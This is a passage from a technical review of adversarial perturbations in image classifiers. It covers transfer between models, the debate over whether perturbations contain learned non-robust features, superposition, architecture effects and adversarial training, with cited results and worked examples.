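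The second stage is a correlation, so something else may increase both similarity and transfer. The most direct test would train models with different degrees of overlap in their data, using several seeds for each degree, and measure targeted transfer between them. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that transfer doesn't require the same training images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains transfer by proposing that networks can learn the same fragile patterns from different samples of the same kind of image.

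The learning task can matter even when the images are the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four ways of learning from images:

- **Supervised learning** predicts a label.
- **Contrastive learning** gives altered copies of the same image similar representations.
- **Masked image modelling** fills in hidden patches.
- **Diffusion** removes added noise.

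Perturbations computed for a network trained in one of these ways hardly transferred to networks trained in the others. The architectures differed too, so the task may not be the only cause. But the result agrees with Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where the training method had an effect even though the architecture stayed the same.

Newer systems that answer questions about images allow a similar comparison. They pass an image through a vision encoder and give the result to a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether untargeted perturbations transferred between systems with different adversarially trained encoders. Transfer was high among encoders based on CLIP, and also between AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, two encoders from another family. It was limited between the families, even though all the systems had the same language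 model. In these systems, transfer depended far more on having related encoders than on sharing a language model.

Measures of representational similarity don't always predict transfer well. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. A regression model predicted the success of transferred attacks with over 90 per cent accuracy for some attack types, but the results varied between subsets of the data. One difficulty is that the similarity scores varied little, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An experiment that deliberately changes the shared data or task can produce a wider range of scores and make a relationship easier to detect.

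### When a perturbation fails to transfer

Failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success, because it has several possible causes besides a difference in features.

The perturbation may be too small, as with G's perturbation on F in the four-pixel example. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) examines iBOT, MSN, MAE and DINOv2, which are encoders trained on unlabelled images. Transfer between them was limited when the typical change was about 2.6 grey levels per pixel value, but improved greatly at about 6.4 levels with stronger attack methods. Someone who tested only the smaller size might have concluded that the encoders shared very little. Plotting the transfer rate against the budget avoids this mistake, as does Maho and colleagues' method of lengthening the perturbation until the destination model makes an error.

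Resizing can remove the pattern before it reaches the destination model, as in the shrinking experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues. To check for this, one can resize the altered image to the destination's input size and back, then run the source model on it again. If the source no longer outputs the target label, resizing alone could explain the failure. Resizing doesn't explain the 0.4 per cent that Springer and colleagues measured on CLIP, because CLIP and ResNet50 both take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

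An attack can also overfit to its source network, finding a pattern that depends on that network's accidental details. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The attack started from a white image instead of a photograph, changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and kept each change that brought the encoder's representation closer to a chosen target. It made up to 50,000 attempts per image and changed fewer than 1 per cent of the values on average. CLIP ranked the intended ImageNet class first out of 1,000 for 94.1 per cent of its images, and DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, did so for 85.8 per cent.

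Images made for one of these encoders worked on the other in at most 0.6 per cent of cases. Their different training probably doesn't fully explain this, because the rate was also low, at most 1.1 per cent, between two CLIP models that differed in patch size. Those two models learned the same task and surely have much in common when they process real photographs. The search used no gradients and began without a photograph, so the rates don't apply directly to ordinary perturbations, but they show that a targeted image can be highly effective on one model and contain almost nothing that a closely related model responds to.

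The best check for whether a perturbation has overfitted to the source model is to try it on a second copy trained with a different random seed. If it fails there, its failure on another architecture is no evidence that the two architectures learned different features. Attacking several copies at once, or randomly shifting and resizing the image during the attack, should favour patterns that the copies share.

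Finally, a perturbation may fail to transfer because the destination model is hard to mislead with any perturbation of that size. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses question-answering systems with a standard CLIP encoder or one of three adversarially trained versions, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. Untargeted perturbations computed on standard CLIP with a budget of 4/255 succeeded in 35.0 per cent of cases on CLIP itself, and in 0.0, 0.6 and 0.0 per cent on the other three. Adversarial training probably changed some of the features, but it also made the encoders less sensitive to small changes of every kind, and either effect could prevent transfer. Transfer rates among the three adversarially trained encoders were higher.

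Comparing transfer in both directions can help to separate these effects. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images built on three encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Perturbations made for the CLIP and Swin detectors succeeded against the DINOv2 detector in only 8 to 10 per cent of cases, compared with about 56 per cent between CLIP and Swin. Perturbations made for DINOv2 succeeded in 31 per cent of cases on CLIP and 28 per cent on Swin, so they did contain patterns that the other encoders respond to. The low rate in the first direction is therefore at least partly due to DINOv2's resistance, and doesn't by itself show that DINOv2 relies on quite different features. According to the paper, this resistance is likely due to details of DINOv2's architecture.

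A direct attack on the destination model, with the same images, targets and budget, shows how much success is possible there. Dividing each entry by the destination's diagonal entry, $T_{AB}/T_{BB}$, gives transfer as a fraction of that success. A transfer rate of 10 per cent is small if direct attacks on the destination always work, but large if they work only 15 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes unreliable when direct attacks almost never succeed, as can happen with adversarially trained models at small budgets. A larger budget is then necessary for every model in the matrix, including standard models that a much smaller perturbation would mislead.

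## Whether a perturbation shows a learned feature

Treating a perturbation as a sign of what a model has learned assumes that the model responds to the pattern in the perturbation, and that it does so because the pattern predicted the label in the training data.

If the perturbation changes the label, the model must be responding to something in it, but the model may not have learned that response from the training data. This can happen even in a linear classifier. Suppose one of four pixels is black, with the value 0, in every training image. The gradient of the loss for each weight is proportional to the pixel value the weight multiplies, so it is always zero for this pixel's weights. Ordinary gradient steps therefore leave these weights at their random starting values. If those values favour the target label, an attack will brighten the pixel, even though the model has learned nothing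 about it. In a copy trained from another random seed, brightening the same pixel may make the target label less likely.

Sets of real photographs rarely have a pixel that is black in every image, but the photographs vary very little in many directions of pixel space. A network can keep accidental sensitivities in those directions too.

### Training on perturbed images alone

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* provides the main evidence that perturbations contain patterns learned from data. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ scaled to have a mean of zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

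$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is fragile, or "non-robust" in the paper's terms. For example, a faint texture found on most cats would be fragile if a change of a few grey levels could erase or reverse it.

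The researchers chose a target label for every training image and computed a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output that label. They saved the altered image with the target label in place of the correct one. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these altered images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. This was too small to change what a person saw in the image, so almost every training label looked wrong.

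| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets is more convincing. If the rule assigns cats the target "deer", every picture of a cat in the training set is labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animal would classify an ordinary cat as a deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It must therefore have learned from the perturbations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary images of the target classes.

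With random targets, the new network can also learn from robust features. Suppose a visible, robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but each perturbation moves it slightly towards the label, creating a faint correlation that the network can learn. With fixed targets, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would learn to associate cats with the label "dog". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier that used only ten robust features. After training on the images with random targets, it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. With fixed targets, its accuracy was 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with a total accuracy of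 88 per cent, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent, so robust features could explain a larger share of it than Goh's comparison implies.

The researchers also trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets, which they had perturbed using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations misled an ordinary network of that architecture. One would expect this if perturbations transfer when two networks use the same fragile features.

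A feature in this sense only has to predict the label, and may have little to do with the object. Li and colleagues altered unrelated images until a standard classifier's representation of each one matched that of a training image, then gave the altered image the training image's label. These images worked well for supervised learning but much less well for contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached 31 per cent of the accuracy it achieved with ordinary images. When an adversarially trained classifier supplied the representations, the lowest figure was 79 per cent. They conclude that fragile features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of learning than to real features of the images.

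Their objection is about how meaningful the features are, but even a shortcut is something the model learned. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of fragile feature. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with patterns a person would recognise. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset that are independent of any robust feature. The trace of a phone in the bottle photographs would be one such artefact.

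### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can also fool a network without containing any such feature. The attack pushed one ResNet18, $f$, towards the target label $t$ while keeping ten other copies, $f_i$, on the correct label $y$. It minimised

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

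where $L$ is the negative log likelihood of the stated label. A pattern that all the copies had learned would raise the second term, so the attack had to find one that affected only $f$. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a freshly trained copy, then repeated the training experiment with fixed targets. In the table, "shifted label" means the label that the training set gave to images of that class.

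| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on $f$ | Target label on a new copy | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

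Nakkiran's perturbations fooled $f$ almost every time but rarely fooled a new copy. A network trained on them learned to recognise the visible objects under their shifted labels, as if the perturbations weren't there. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a similar result. Networks trained on images from an attack of this kind were 11.3 per cent accurate with random targets and 7.8 per cent accurate with fixed targets. With ordinary PGD, the figures were 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

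In another of Nakkiran's experiments, the data had no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and one label in ten reversed. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the reversed ones, and a perturbation of only half a per cent of the distance from black to white then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data. Its vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels in the training data, not from learning a pattern that predicts the label in new images.

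Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that their original claim was only that some adversarial perturbations come from useful features, so removing the accidental weaknesses would not remove the problem. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for the link with transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer also taught a new network nothing. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Whether a perturbation contains a learned feature depends on how the attack found it, and the perturbations that ordinary PGD finds often do.

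Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that the new network may learn from the old network's labels without needing the perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, so that it made many mistakes, and kept only the training images that the network had mislabelled, along with those wrong labels. A second network trained on these 18,768 unaltered images classified 49.7 per cent of the test set correctly. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified real handwritten digits with 91 per cent accuracy.

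A model's mistaken labels can contain information about its features. If a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, for example, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. Wallace shows that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answer that this is learning features from another model, which is what they claim happens with perturbations. They add that Nakkiran's images also had labels from the attacked network, yet a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct classes. Labels from a trained model are therefore not enough to explain the original result.

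### How common accidental perturbations are

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how many ordinary perturbations are accidents of one trained copy by testing them on four other copies trained with different seeds. It averages the four copies' outputs for the original image, does the same for the altered image, and measures the distance between the two averages. It then divides that distance by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. The score is near 0 if the perturbation barely affects the other copies, and near 1 if it affects them as much as a real change of class.

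Among successful targeted PGD perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet50, 39.6 per cent scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Accidental patterns often need less change than shared ones, so they are most common when the perturbation is small. This is a drawback of fixed-effect comparisons, so they are worth repeating with larger perturbations.

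A second check is to change the perturbed image at random and see whether it keeps the target label. At a budget of 16/255, images with ordinary perturbations kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time after the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Images with perturbations made not to transfer kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time and went back to their original label 85.7 per cent of the time.

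Two training recipes can also differ in how many accidental weaknesses they produce. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that seeks weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. At a budget of 3/255, it reduced the share of perturbations scoring below 0.1 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent. But when the attack used gradients from the other copies, and so had to rely on shared patterns, the smallest successful perturbation was about 3.3 grey levels with or without the method. Someone comparing small perturbations from the two recipes might have concluded that the models had learned different features, when they differed mainly in their accidental weaknesses.

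The score works only if copies trained from different seeds learn the same features. If only one copy learned a real feature, the score would wrongly label a perturbation that used that feature as accidental. The paper also warns that accidental and learned patterns probably lie on a continuous scale, with many perturbations containing some of each.

### Features that share dimensions

A perturbation can contain a pattern that the model has learned to detect but does not use as evidence for the target label. Stevinson and colleagues explain how superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, can cause this. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a representation of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the directions for different labels must overlap.

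If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the representation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. With directions of length one, measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It does little harm when few features are present at once, as in most ordinary images, but an attack can create combinations of features that ordinary images rarely contain.

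For an example, take a model that stores evidence for three labels, A, B and C, in two dimensions. The directions are $v_A = (1, 0)$, $v_B = (0, 1)$ and $v_C = (0.6, -0.8)$, and the model uses the same directions to compute the logits:

$$z_A = a_A + 0.6\,a_C, \qquad z_B = a_B - 0.8\,a_C, \qquad z_C = a_C + 0.6\,a_A - 0.8\,a_B$$

If an image contains evidence for only one label, the model gives that label, so each kind of evidence works as intended. Suppose instead that an image has evidence of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and an attack adds 0.1 for C.

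| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit before | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Evidence after | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Logit after | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.06 |

The label changes from B to A, although the evidence for A and B is the same as before. The added pattern is a feature that the model learned as evidence for C, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as evidence for A. One way to check is to show the model the pattern by itself, which here produces the label C.

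Stevinson and colleagues' rule for the best L2 perturbation of a small linear network, given earlier in words, is their Proposition 1. If $h = W_e x$, $z = W_d h$ and $w_k$ is the row of $W_d$ for label $k$, the perturbation that most increases the lead of label $k$ over label $j$ satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the representation by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the lead by $(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta \cdot g$, where $g = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta \cdot g$ is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \lVert g\rVert_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points in the direction of $g$.

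In the example, the best perturbation from B to A changes the evidence for A, B and C in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.4, so about half of the squared change is in the evidence for C. A region share or a picture would show the C pattern most clearly.

The networks in their first experiments had a similar task. Each input number was evidence for one label, and the correct label was the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers could check that a perturbation hadn't changed it. PGD's perturbations matched the prediction closely, with the average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 mentioned earlier. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were labels, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

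The same theory explains why some perturbations transfer between networks. When the input numbers varied independently, networks with different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of perturbations transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs made the arrangements more alike and raised the rate to 33 per cent. When the links joined all the labels in a ring, so that evidence for neighbouring labels often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred. A perturbation can therefore transfer because two networks have the same interference, even if neither has learned the pattern as evidence for the target.

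These are toy models, and the effect is weaker in more realistic ones. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the logits. In one case, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They used the output weights to predict these side effects and compared the predictions with the measured changes, leaving out the original label and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each label. The two-dimensional network was 58.7 per cent accurate, and the ten-dimensional one was 89.3 per cent accurate. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.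 Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the only cause.

### Changing pixels and changing representations

It might seem better to skip the pixels and compare changes to the representations directly. Gupta and colleagues show why this fails without further work. Suppose a network computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates, $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and corrects for this in its output weights, $\tilde w = Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The corrections cancel:

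$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta)$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, so any pixel perturbation has the same effect on both. If we add a change $r$ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot r$ and the second's by $w \cdot Qr$, which is generally different. When $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $r$ is the best change for the first network, its effect on the second averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$ times the original effect. For 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 4 per cent of the original effect, and half the time the change moves the second network's output in the opposite direction.

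They tested the idea on ten ResNet18 networks trained identically except for the random seed. Using 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class, they looked for a single change that would make a network assign the same chosen label to every image. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attack had not used. Changes to inner layers transferred much less often. They occasionally worked at the first layer, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1, far above the usual 8/255, so the experiment tested only strong perturbations.

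Pixel perturbations are suitable for comparing models because all the models share the same pixel coordinates. However, the two networks in the proof have identical perturbations and different representations, so pixel perturbations can show that two models respond to images in the same way, but not that they compute the response in the same way.

### What the architecture contributes

A perturbation can also contain patterns that come from the network's design. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained a separate network to infer a classifier's design from the perturbations computed on it. They used 135 convolutional classifiers, one for each combination of five architectures, three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three levels of weight sparsity. Kernel size is the width in pixels of the patch each filter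 covers, the activation function is the nonlinear step between layers, and weight sparsity is the share of weights set to zero.

The perturbations came from seven kinds of attack, some of which used gradients while others used only the classifier's outputs. The network could recover properties of a classifier, such as its kernel size and activation function, from perturbations of images it had not seen. In the main test, these perturbations came from the same 135 classifiers as in training, so the network may partly have recognised individual classifiers and remembered their properties. Even so, perturbations differ recognisably between classifiers that perform the same task, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers learned different things about the objects.

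A network's design can leave a pattern in a perturbation even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose the first layer's filters are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so that along a row they cover pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. The input gradient adds up the contributions from every position. If these are independent and similar in size, the gradient at every second pixel will typically be about 1.4 times as large as at its neighbours, and an L2 perturbation would contain a fine, regular pattern.

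Comparing models with the same architecture removes most of this problem, which is one reason the two ResNet34 bottle classifiers were a good choice. When the architectures differ, a low transfer rate is also hard to interpret, as with the stem in the comparison of 69 architectures.

Weight randomisation directly tests whether a pattern comes from the network's design rather than its training. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), after noticing that a saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the map changed. For some popular methods it hardly changed, so those maps could not have shown much of what the network had learned.

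You can apply the test to perturbations by keeping the architecture and preprocessing, replacing all the trained weights with random values, and repeating the attack with the same image, target and L2 budget. A fixed budget works better than a fixed effect, because a random network may give the unperturbed image any label. If the same grid, border or frequency peak appears with several sets of random weights, training isn't needed to explain it. A second version of the test trains the network on the same training images with shuffled labels. Any pattern that remains doesn't depend on a real connection between the images and their labels.

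Two trained copies of a network can have perturbations with a cosine similarity near zero, so a cosine near zero between a trained network's perturbation and a random network's is weak evidence of a learned feature. It is more useful to compare how much of each perturbation falls in each image region and frequency band, with the difference between networks trained from different seeds as a baseline.

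Passing the test doesn't prove that a pattern is a learned feature. The perturbations Nakkiran designed to fool a single copy depend on that copy's exact weights, so randomising the weights should destroy them too. The same is true of the pixel that was always black, whose weights were random from the start.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The claims in this table need increasingly specific experiments, and meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others.

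| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The perturbation gives one trained network the target label | That copy is sensitive to something in the perturbation, for this image and at this size |
| The same coarse pattern appears with random weights | The architecture or preprocessing can produce the pattern without training |
| The pattern recurs across seeds, and the perturbation gives new copies the target label | The training recipe reliably produces the sensitivity |
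| The same happens across different architectures trained on the same data | The data are a likely source of the sensitivity |
| A new network trained only on perturbed images, with fixed target labels, classifies ordinary images correctly | The perturbations contain patterns that predict labels in ordinary images |
| Removing a specific pattern from the training images and retraining changes the test results as predicted | Models trained on the original images relied on that pattern |

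The experiment with fixed targets could have shown whether the pink and green bands in the bottle study contain a trace of the phone. Researchers would perturb every photograph in the Disjoint training set until the Disjoint model gave it the other manufacturer's label, then train a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. Each photograph's original phone trace would then be paired with the wrong label. If the new network still labelled ordinary iPhone and Samsung photographs "manufacturer 1", and Huawei and Redmi photographs "manufacturer 2", it must have learned the phone trace from the perturbations. The test set has both manufacturers' bottles for every phone, so the results would also show whether the labels depended on the phone or the printing.

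## Comparing adversarially trained models

Perturbations from standard models usually look like noise, and some depend on quirks of a single training run. Adversarial training makes the perturbations larger and easier to interpret, but it also changes which features the model uses.

### What adversarial training rewards

Adversarial training uses the min-max objective given earlier to minimize the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image. Each update changes the weights, so the program has to run a new PGD attack on every batch.

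A linear classifier shows which features survive this process. Suppose the images of two classes differ in 1,001 pixels. One pixel is on average 0.3 above mid-grey in class A and 0.3 below it in class B. For each of the other 1,000, the average difference from mid-grey is only 0.01. Every pixel varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The most accurate classifier weights each pixel in proportion to its 0.3 or 0.01 and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Using only the strong pixel lowers this to 93.3 per cent, so the faint pixels together provide useful evidence.

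An attack that can change every pixel by up to 0.03 can reverse the evidence from all 1,000 faint pixels, because their average signal is only a third of that. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 9 per cent, while the second still scores 91 per cent. If a pixel has a weight of $w_i > 0$ and an average signal of $\mu_i$, its average contribution to the correct label's margin under an L-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon$ is $w_i(\mu_i - \epsilon)$. This is negative when the signal is smaller than the budget, so adversarial training drives the weights of the faint pixels to zero.

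An average image of class A now needs a change of 0.3 to reach a tie, about sixteen times the 0.018 needed for the first classifier. The change has to darken the one pixel that visibly separates the classes, which makes the image look more like class B. In photographs, the features are patterns spread over many pixels, but the same reasoning applies. If a model doesn't use the patterns that a small change can reverse, an attack has to add larger patterns, which are more likely to be visible parts of the target.

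The inner attack makes training slow, which is a drawback for comparisons that need several seeds per recipe. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, timed a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with broader classes. On two graphics processors, standard training took 17.7 hours and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 127.5. Using a single step from a random start cut this to 39.8 hours. The single-step model resisted small perturbations better than the seven-step model but resisted large ones less well.

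### Matching another image's representation

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed a difference between standard and adversarially trained networks by targeting another image's representation instead of a label. Springer and colleagues later used this attack in their transfer test, but Engstrom and colleagues at first set no limit on the size of the change. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image had almost the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it came to look like the target, with the same recognisable features, though it was not an exact copy.

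When the change to the source image was kept small, the standard network's representation of the altered image still came close to the target's. With the adversarially trained network, a close match required a change much larger than the perturbations used in its training. Training on small perturbations had therefore changed how the network responded to large ones. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, some of the target's features were visible in the altered image.

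The method also worked for target images from classes that were not in the training data. Engstrom and colleagues also tested raising one number in the representation at a time. In the adversarially trained network, raising a given number added the same recognisable pattern to any starting image, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs for which the number was highest. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people.

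### When gradients look meaningful

Other kinds of robust training have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with added Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. They then used PGD to raise the target class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 40, or about 26 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. On a standard network, a perturbation this large only made the photograph look grainy. On the smoothed network and on an adversarially trained one, it added recognisable features of the target class.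 The attack tended to produce a single object with more smoothing noise and scattered fragments with less. Kaur and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and did not measure it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) later derived a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise, which fits their observation.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image has a part along this surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part that leads off it. Let $g$ be the input gradient of one of the model's outputs and $g_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that points off the surface. A tiny random change $u$ alters the output by about $g \cdot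 u$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the mean squared change in the output is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. Keeping only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, $u_{\text{off}}$, gives $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

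If the model's output barely changes when noise moves an image off the surface of plausible images, the model's gradient must lie almost entirely along that surface. Small steps along the gradient then lead to other plausible images.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but a model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. It can lose sensitivity off the surface without doing worse on the training images. The pixel that was black in every training image is a simple example, because a penalty on the size of the input gradient shrinks its leftover random weights towards zero.

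Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks trained to different degrees of robustness, using ten seeds and several training methods. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They measured how meaningful a gradient looked by comparing it with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable.

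With little robust training, the networks were accurate but reacted more strongly to noise off the surface than along it, and their gradients did not look much like the diffusion model's. With a moderate amount, they became less sensitive to noise off the surface than along it, stayed accurate, and had the gradients most similar to the diffusion model's. Further robust training made the networks insensitive to changes along the surface too. Their accuracy then fell steeply and their gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's, so the most robust model is not the one with the most readable gradients.

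Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. They have not rigorously proved that robust training must produce this pattern, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute. But there is also evidence for the reverse effect. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have readable gradients and found that this made them more robust.

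The theory gives no reason to expect robust models to avoid shortcuts, because it predicts that an ideal classifier's gradient covers the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In the Disjoint bottle photographs, the trace of the phone predicts the label perfectly, so an ideal classifier for that training set could use the trace.

### A readable picture of a different model

When a model's perturbations look like noise, adversarially training it can make them clearer, but the clearer perturbations don't necessarily show what the original model learned. Training changes the weights and may change which features the model relies on. In the linear example, the original classifier got about half of its evidence from the faint pixels, and the robust one ignored them. A perturbation computed on the robust classifier would therefore not show that the original used those pixels.

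The change is also measurable in deep networks. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without adversarial examples. They limited the adversarial perturbations to an L-infinity budget of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels. They then tested both versions on altered photographs without further training.

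| ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | Reversed colours | Textures replaced, outlines kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.5% | 23.3% | 11.1% |

The adversarially trained network did worse on the first two sets but better when the textures were misleading. It also did better after repeated median filtering, which removes fine texture and keeps strong edges. Itazuri and colleagues conclude that it relied more on large structures and less on fine texture.

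A faint shortcut may lie in fine texture. If the trace of the phone in the bottle photographs is weaker than the training budget, adversarial training on Disjoint could stop the model from using it. The pink and green bands would then disappear from the perturbations, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the original model had no camera shortcut. The printing differences, which the model was supposed to use, are also very small, so the same training could stop it from using them too.

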